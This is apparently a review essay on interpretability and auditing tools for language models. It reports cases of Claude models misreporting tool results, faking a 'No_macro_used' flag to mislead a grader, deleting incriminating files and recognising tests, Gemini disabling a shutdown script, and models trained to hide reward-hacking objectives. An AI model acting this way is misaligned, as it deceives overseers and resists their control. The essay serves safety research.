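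The follow-up also tested whether a good reconstruction is evidence of a true description. It trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the guesses used for the warm start. In one run, Claude wrote guesses in which every statement was meant to be false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. A likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67. The normal version was hardly trustworthy either, since its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

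The NLA for Opus 4.6 was evidently much better than these small ones, so the percentages don't apply to it. But the result does show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee that an NLA's explanations are true, which makes the original paper's independent checks more important.

One such check edits a description and observes whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. When the steering was strong enough, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of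 the lines were odd. The result shows that descriptions can identify something that causally influences the output, but a debugger would still have to check each description.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Anthropic first described the problem in the model's February 2026 system card, a report on its pre-release tests. In the main example, the model answered in Russian to a user who wrote in distress at 3 AM, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

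Signs of Russian appeared in the model's activations before the word "vodka", the obvious explanation for the Russian reply. At the word "next", a tool that describes activations in free text produced the claim that "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse autoencoder latent that promotes words such as "Moscow" also became active at "next". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They present the case as an NLA result. The system card describes the same case and calls the free-text tool an activation oracle, but it seems to have been an early NLA.

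They also examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the NLA's descriptions at each point for the names of languages. The name of the reply's eventual language appeared long before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random.

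Very slight cues seemed to make the model fixate on the user's "real" language, so the researchers suspected malformed fine-tuning data. Perhaps someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would predict the responses better if it could infer each prompt's original language from small oddities of phrasing. It might then make the same kind of inference about a real user who had written in English all along. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

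This is probably the best published example of researchers using a model's activations to make a specific, correct guess about its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that NLAs helped to find the data "that caused this". The paper claims only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, which fits the evidence better because the researchers do not report retraining the model without the malformed pairs. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and other data may have contributed.

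Neither the paper nor the system card reports a repair, though Anthropic may have made one before release, since the failure occurred in early versions. Neither gives the rate of language switching before and after a change to the data, so the case supports NLAs as a way to find a likely source of the failure but provides no evidence about whether they lead to better repairs.

The larger gap is that no investigator worked on the same failure without the tool. The failure is a mismatch between the language of the prompt and the language of the reply, so an obvious next step is to search the fine-tuning data for the same mismatch, which standard language-identification software can do easily. The results might well include the malformed pairs, though someone would have to separate them from legitimate examples such as translation exercises. The NLA's distinctive contribution was the idea that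 the English prompts were translations, which would have narrowed the search.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have produced the same observation from a supervised tool. That is a good reason to prefer an NLA to a probe, which needs a label beforehand, or to an activation oracle, which answers the questions it is given. It is a weaker reason to prefer an NLA to a data search, which could have started from the failure alone.

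The paper's appendix describes a second case of tracing a failure to training data. Opus 4.6 would calculate that the answer to a maths problem was 24, then repeatedly write 48, with signs of growing frustration. The researchers called this "answer thrashing". They had already hypothesised that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers attached, and they used NLAs to investigate. The case may therefore show that NLAs can provide evidence for a hypothesis about training data, but it does not show that they can lead researchers to one. Searching the training set for the problem and checking its answer would test the hypothesis more directly.

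### A misreported tool result

Reading activations seems more useful when the question is how the model arrived at an answer. In automated behavioural audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported what its tools had returned. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

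The output has at least two possible explanations. The model might have intended to deceive the user about the tool, or it might have worked out the answer itself and repeated that. A developer would worry much more about the first. When Anthropic initially examined the activations, it found latents related to bugs and deception, which suggested the first explanation.

The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output through its effects on later latents. The model had computed an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a latent for "ends in 91" was active there. A latent for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the reply, but the model reported the earlier answer. The NLA's descriptions fitted this account, mentioning deception only at the token where the model gave the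 wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had fallen back on its own calculation and only then registered that its report was misleading.

This is good evidence that a model's internals can separate causes that look alike from outside. It also shows the risk of relying on a cruder method, because anyone who had stopped at the first set of latents would have concluded that the model was planning a deception. The more detailed method corrected that conclusion, at least for this transcript.

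A behavioural test could have addressed much of the same question. If the model misreports results because it already has an answer, it should stop when it cannot work out the answer in advance, for example when the tool returns a random number. Anthropic does not report this experiment. It would be easy to run on hundreds of prompts, whereas the graph covers only one. However, it would not show whether the model detects the discrepancy after giving its answer.

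Another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that interpretations of a model's intent can go beyond what has been checked. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. Anyone reading the code could already see the macro and the false variable, so what the descriptions added was a plausible motive.

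To study such motives, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a toy problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the difference. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering in a random direction did, which is decent evidence that the descriptions had captured a belief about the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

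### Good behaviour in a recognised test

Evaluation awareness is the clearest reason to examine a model's internals, because a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer on principle can produce the same transcript as one that refuses because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had this problem with early versions of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

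In those tests the model stated its suspicions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to measure awareness that the model did not mention. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an NLA description for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. One such description was enough to count the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

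On 10 of 16 evaluations, this method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In a control set of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

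Nobody can check these figures against the model's true beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the measurement changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measurement on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise.

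This is fairly convincing evidence that the NLA detects something related to evaluation awareness. The percentages mean little, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, so it misses some cases. It may also count some harmless ones. A description noting that a problem was in SWE-bench format counted as awareness, but a model can recognise a famous benchmark without solving its problems any differently.

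A simpler alternative is to show the model its transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work, and that linear probes might too. They object that the model could reach a conclusion when asked that it had not reached while responding, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both are reasonable concerns about what might go wrong, but the paper does not report how often the model's answer differs from the NLA's output, or which is right when they differ.

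### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Detecting awareness does not show that it affects behaviour. An earlier investigation, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to measure the effect by suppressing the relevant representations. Anthropic believed this investigation was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release.

The researchers first looked for what had changed during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, compared an early version of the model with the final one, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. On tests for misalignment, several of the biggest increases were in latents for fake or fictional material. One responded to false statements and promoted words such as "fake" and "suspicious", and another responded to machine-generated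 text. Activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

One set of tests, the synthetic honeypots, used invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity and a motive to do something wrong. In these tests, the latents were measured only on the prompts, before the model had responded, so the latents could not simply be reflecting the model's own remarks about being tested.

The method needed no advance guess about what had changed, which is the feature of sparse autoencoders that the behavioural camp finds hardest to match. In this instance, though, the outputs contained the same clue. The researchers had also noticed the model mentioning tests more often as training went on. And a technique called logit diff amplification made the change easier to see without using activations at all. It takes the scores that an old and a new model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the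 difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If a token scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, it scores 3 in the amplified model when $\alpha = 1$. On the honeypots, the amplified model called the situation a test more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its response.

The suppression experiments showed more than these outputs could. The researchers steered the model away from ten latents and four directions related to fiction, hypothetical situations or testing. They built one of the directions by subtracting activations for a prompt about a real scenario from those for a prompt about a fictional one. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80% of the 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 made the remarks significantly less common. Suppressing some of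 them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of the scenarios. In one scenario, it deleted files that would have incriminated it. Suppressing ten random latents of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the network alone does not explain the effect.

On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, but on a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without any steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for only part of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over earlier models.

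That conclusion seems about right, and it would have been difficult to reach from outputs alone. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test would still leave any in which the model recognised the test without saying so. The main behavioural alternative is to make the tests more realistic, but that changes the situation as well as the model's view of it, whereas steering leaves the prompt unchanged.

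Steering to suppress a direction labelled "fictional" might make the model worse because the direction might also carry information about ethics. The researchers think this is unlikely given how they built and interpreted the directions, but they can't exclude it. They also chose the steering strengths by trial and error to produce visible effects, and they noted that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. When they checked an earlier version of the model without steering, the four latents from the first comparison only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. The suppressed model's 8 to 9% rate therefore suggests that the test results were too flattering, but it isn't a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

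The investigation also did not explain what caused the change. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so that training may have strengthened the model's representations of artificial situations. Retraining without those scenarios, or with more realistic ones, would test this idea. The white-box study compared existing versions of the model, so it could identify what had changed inside them but not which training data was responsible.

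## The case for simple directions before features and circuits

Anthropic used both sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents and directions built from contrasting prompts to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The SAE had to be trained separately, while computing each direction takes little more than a subtraction. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind presented the audit as an example for the field. They noted that the latents had not worked better than the simple directions, despite the effort researchers had put into SAEs.

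The team agrees with advocates of mechanistic diagnosis that researchers can answer useful questions by studying activations. But it wants researchers to start with the simplest method that might work, even if that method doesn't use activations, and to try SAEs or circuits only when simpler methods fail. The team calls this "method minimalism."

### A measurable task and the cheapest tool

On this view, a researcher should first choose a proxy task, which is a task on today's models with a measurable result. Success at it should be evidence of progress towards some larger goal. If the larger goal is to find out what a deceptive model is pursuing, the proxy might be to extract a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. The shop wants an assistant that follows its refund rules, so its proxy task might be to predict which replies in 200 new chats will contain a forbidden promise.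 Some proxies are bad. A lie detector that only detects written admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that lies without saying so.

The researcher then tries the methods that take little effort. These include changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), forcing the answer to begin with chosen words, such as "My secret plan is", and using linear probes and steering. The team suggests checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is making progress.

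The team needed only the first two methods for one of its own investigations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment, where it had to request each new problem. Partway through the set, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was in the same environment, even when prompted to allow the shutdown.

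Gemini's chain of thought suggested that this behaviour, which looks like self-preservation, came from confusion, because Gemini could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time.

Changing the prompt tested the explanation directly. The chain of thought alone would have been weak evidence, because a model can write a misleading account of its reasons. The result may not apply to other models, since Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

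### Why the team gave up on full reverse-engineering

The DeepMind team used to aim for a near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. It now thinks that goal remains far out of reach, but that very incomplete accounts have already been useful. The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible part but little on the rest.

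The team also regrets spending much of 2024 designing SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what an improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would clearly be valuable, but if an SAE's error falls by a tenth and is still large, it's hard to say what new things someone debugging a model can do. The team thinks it learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks that people cared about for other reasons.

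This is a claim about where the next researcher would be most useful, not a claim that reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop working on it. It rests partly on a series of experiments in which simpler tools outperformed SAEs.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published the results that led the team to give SAEs lower priority. They trained probes on 4,046 messages to tell from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful messages included jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying, and some harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used 3,850 messages from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

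The researchers expected SAEs to do well on this test. An ordinary linear probe can use every coordinate of an activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training messages. A probe limited to a few SAE latents would be less able to do this, and if those latents represented meaningful concepts such as danger or violence, it should work better on new jailbreaks.

The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new messages. No single latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new messages, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats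 closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. Using reconstructions instead of the activations themselves lowered AUC by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of message, but on new kinds it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with one fine-tuned on chats. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar messages. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 misorders about 1 pair of messages in 1,000, and a drop of 0.048 raises that to about 49.

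The linear probe was almost perfect on this task, so SAEs had little room to do better. The task also involved only one concept. Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified changing direction, and they cited other groups' work on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

### 113 classification tasks

The broadest of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), used 113 datasets. Each dataset covered a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a tweet was happy. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

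They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other good tools. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network. They chose the best one using validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added a probe built on SAE latents to the candidates and repeated the procedure. This avoids the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs, picking whichever does best on the test data, and reporting that SAEs beat the baseline.

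With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe performed best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing it for those datasets slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also changed the test texts in eight further datasets, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and the SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression.

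In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a companion post, Kantamneni and Engels say they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Their conclusions were "substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier. This seems a good reason to be wary of any SAE success that nobody has seriously tried to match with simpler methods.

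### Finding and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods could detect whether a text involves a given concept and steer a model so that its replies involve it. The tests used two sizes of Gemma 2 and 500 concepts at each of four layers. The concepts came from an online list of descriptions for latents in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, so each concept was supposed to have a matching latent.

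For each concept, the researchers gave the supervised methods 144 labelled texts, half of which involved the concept. A language model wrote the positive examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the training data for one concept cost under a cent. By comparison, Google used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to produce Gemma Scope. However, Gemma Scope covers far more than 500 concepts, and anyone can now download it.

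In the steering test, a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1} = 1.5,$$

while a zero on any of them gives an overall score of zero. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing a concept into a reply that no longer makes sense. The averages across both models were as follows.

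| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
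| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs did worse at detection mainly because their latents were chosen by description. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a latent, its AUC was only 0.025 below that of the difference of means. Counting words did almost as well. Many of the concepts may have been shallow enough to find with a text search, or the machine-written examples may have been easy to recognise.

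For steering, the difference of means beat the SAE latents by 0.074, but prompting beat the difference of means by 0.655. Prompting also improved sharply on the larger model, while the difference of means hardly improved. As evidence for method minimalism, these results support trying a prompt first more strongly than they support trying a direction before an SAE.

The linear probe's results suggest that simple directions are not interchangeable. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents, perhaps because it relied on coordinates that have little effect on what the model writes.

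### Why a sparse autoencoder can lose to a probe

Suppose each activation of the shop's assistant has three coordinates. The first is 10 if the chat is about a parcel and 0 if not. The second is 10 if the customer is angry and 0 if not. The third is 1 if the assistant is about to promise a forbidden refund and 0 if not. The shop has eight chats, one for each combination.

A linear probe trained on these chats can learn to ignore the two large coordinates and use the third. It separates the chats perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

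Now suppose an SAE has room for only two latents and minimises its reconstruction error, ignoring the sparsity penalty for simplicity. It does best to use one latent for parcels and the other for anger. For the third coordinate, it can do no better than guess the average, 0.5, every time. The squared error is then 0.25 for each chat. The total variance is 25 for each of the large coordinates and 0.25 for the small one, so the fraction of variance explained is

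$$1 - \frac{0.25}{25 + 25 + 0.25} \approx 0.995.$$

The SAE's reconstruction keeps 99.5% of the variance but loses all information about forbidden promises, so any probe trained on it performs at chance, with an AUC of 0.5. SAE training rewards reconstructing whatever varies most, regardless of whether it matters to the shop. The probe trained on the original activations could find this property, even though it barely changes them, because it was trained with labels.

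A larger SAE would have room for the missing property, but it might split that property across several latents. Suppose 60 of 100 forbidden promises go to calm customers and 40 to angry ones, and each group has its own latent. The latent for calm customers is active on the 60 and inactive on the other 40 and on every harmless chat. If ties count as half, its AUC is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Adding the two latents together would restore a perfect score, but the shop would need to know which latents to add, and labelled chats are the easiest way to find out.

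Real SAEs have thousands or millions of latents and usually lose much less than in this example. But an SAE can still reconstruct activations well with a poor set of latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating artificial data from features they had chosen. In the conference version of the paper, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Language models may not be built from such tidy features, so we can't infer much about Gemma from the recovery rate, but the experiment shows that variance explained is a bad measure of whether an SAE has found the right features.

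Smith and colleagues considered two other explanations for their results. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would have no small set of latents for it. An SAE may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not necessarily make it select the meaningful ones.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in a published exchange with the DeepMind team that a perfect SAE might well have lost too. He thought the experiment mostly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that developers need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't, whatever the reason. Both points seem right, because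 the reason for the loss hardly matters to a developer choosing a detector but does matter when deciding whether better SAEs are worth building.

### A 2026 retest of steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs because it relied on bad descriptions of the latents. They relabelled latents for Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent received a tag as its label if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They also filtered out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

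With these labels, SAE steering came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, and matched it on several forums. Steered replies included the intended topic nearly as often as prompted ones, but prompting still had the better overall score. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

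Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because the LoRA score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts, while the new SAE scores come from simpler topics, on which prompting also improved. Their selection procedure also starts from whatever the SAE represents well, but a developer usually starts with a failure, and the SAE may have no good latent for it. When they tested 100 random latents with the original descriptions, they got scores about as poor as those of Wu and colleagues.

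Prompting still ranks above SAEs for steering on this benchmark, as it did in 2025, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how researchers chose the latents. The retest didn't compare SAEs with linear probes as detectors, so it doesn't change the detection results. The DeepMind team mentions one counterexample to those results, a study in which SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, although they did worse on English-only data. The team also reports similar strengths and weaknesses in transcoders, a related tool that approximates what a component of the network computes rather than a single activation.

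### Properties that nobody has labelled

In all three of the 2025 studies, the investigator knew in advance which concept to look for, which a linear probe requires and an SAE does not. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They think this difference explains why the literature on SAEs seems so contradictory, since the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts.

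While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE latents that best separated harmful messages from harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe trained on that data could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the linear probe with the SAE. The probe outperformed the SAE, but its excellent score was partly due to the SAE having exposed this flaw in the data.

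They were not sure they would have noticed the flaw without the SAE, except by reading the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with a linear probe. They ran the trained probe on a large body of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. If a probe for harmful requests gives its highest scores to bland instructions, something is wrong with the probe's training data. The method needs a labelled dataset, so it can find an unexpected flaw in the data for a known question but not a new question.

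The distinction between detecting known properties and discovering unknown ones fits the evidence well, but it only explains why SAEs do worse at detection. Their success at discovery needs to be tested separately against simpler methods, such as having a language model read the same texts. Marks admits that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in one auditing game, where he had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

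Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where developers know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies had learned to rely partly on gender. Researchers inspected the latents it used and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. This required no examples labelled by gender, which a difference of means would have needed. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

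Another participant in the exchange doubted that the situation would come up much, because a developer willing to put effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead. The shop could do this by writing a few dozen chats in which calm customers have late parcels and angry customers have other complaints. But it would be much harder to collect examples that separate a model's honest answers from answers it gives because it predicts people will believe them, if nobody can tell which is which.

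### The objection that baselines select against understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay by a blogger writing as yogesh, rejects the middle position altogether. It distinguishes between learning something real about how a model works and improving a chosen metric. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to do both, but yogesh expects the second goal to displace the first, because "the metric moved" is so much easier to show than "we learned something". Using internals also takes more work than prompting, which needs no activations or SAE. If everyone judges both approaches by the same metric, the projects that survive will be those that happened to beat a prompt, regardless of how much they taught researchers about the model.

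The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). According to yogesh, NLAs don't explain a model's computation, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and they can't be trusted for safety, because the descriptions may be invented. The first criticism is fair, and the tool's developers acknowledge the limitation. The second goes too far, since NLA descriptions helped researchers guess correctly that some of Claude's training data was malformed, even though the descriptions included false claims.

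The DeepMind team's best answer is that a proxy task can measure understanding. If researchers think they know why a model does something, they can predict how a particular change will affect its behaviour, then make the change and check the prediction. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour passed such a test. Success at extracting a hidden goal from a model is also measurable, and a researcher can hardly succeed without learning something about the model. Comparisons with baselines would then select against understanding only when the task doesn't require it.

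That answer works less well for research whose benefits nobody can foresee. Other critics point out that Newton and Darwin could not have named a practical task for their theories in advance, and a two-week limit would probably not have helped them. The team concedes that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. The team thinks many interpretability researchers already do such research because they enjoy it, but gives no figure for how many.

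The disagreement matters more for funding research than for fixing a particular model. If one line in the system prompt stops the forbidden refunds and still works in tests on new chats, the shop has no reason to pay for an SAE, even if researchers could have learned something from it about how models represent lateness.

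## Controlled tests of tools for finding hidden failures

Advocates of mechanistic diagnosis expect examining a model's internals to help most in finding failures that nobody has specified. Researchers can test this with auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and auditors try to find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can grade every answer. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

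### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game about reward models, which are separate models that imitate human ratings to score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring a recipe highly whenever it contains chocolate. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it did so.

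The resulting model put chocolate in omelettes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. It also exploited errors that were only described in its training documents. The behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Anthropic gave them varying levels of access and withheld the training data from one team. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed.

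The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were active. One latent responded to text about errors in reward models, which led the team to the invented documents.

The team could have succeeded without reading any activations, so its success does not show that it extracted something the model was hiding. When Anthropic entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, the search found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

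The SAE did have an advantage when the investigation started from the behaviour. A search for the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the latents active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Anthropic switched those latents on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate. Starting from active latents requires no guess about the cause, which seems a benefit, although someone who found only recipes would presumably have tried a different search.

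The SAE may also have helped mainly as a way to search for the incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later study in which automated auditors investigated the same model. The auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

Auditors found some clues without using an SAE or the data. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer for it, in the form of a private note about what not to mention, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid discussing reward models. It also revealed more when it wrote the user's side of the conversation.

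Four teams are too few to separate the quality of the tools from the skill of the people using them, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance. The game mostly supports giving auditors the training data, though even this lesson may not apply to failures whose cause isn't stated in any document.

### AuditBench: 56 models and one investigator

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a single automated investigator, which used one tool at a time. They fine-tuned each target model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary chats. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one version favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive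 feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. For the shop, the first method would use chats in which the assistant promises forbidden refunds, and the second would use news articles reporting that it does.

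Many of the models then described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers used an automated attacker to extract these confessions, and had another model rewrite them as answers that revealed nothing. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and the rest with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The models trained with KTO confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

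Besides ordinary chat, the black-box tools let the investigator force the opening words of the target's answer (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue raw text outside any chat (text completion). Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran the target on them and returned the results. Another tool provided transcripts that the auditing agent Petri had produced with its default scenarios.

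Two of the five white-box tools steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the activations typical of confessions. The other three were an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens. The activation oracle answers questions about activations in plain language. The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end, and lists the words the model would then predict.

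A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses described the planted behaviour. In the text, Sheshadri and colleagues give an overall rate for only one white-box tool, which is included in the overall rates below.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
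| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
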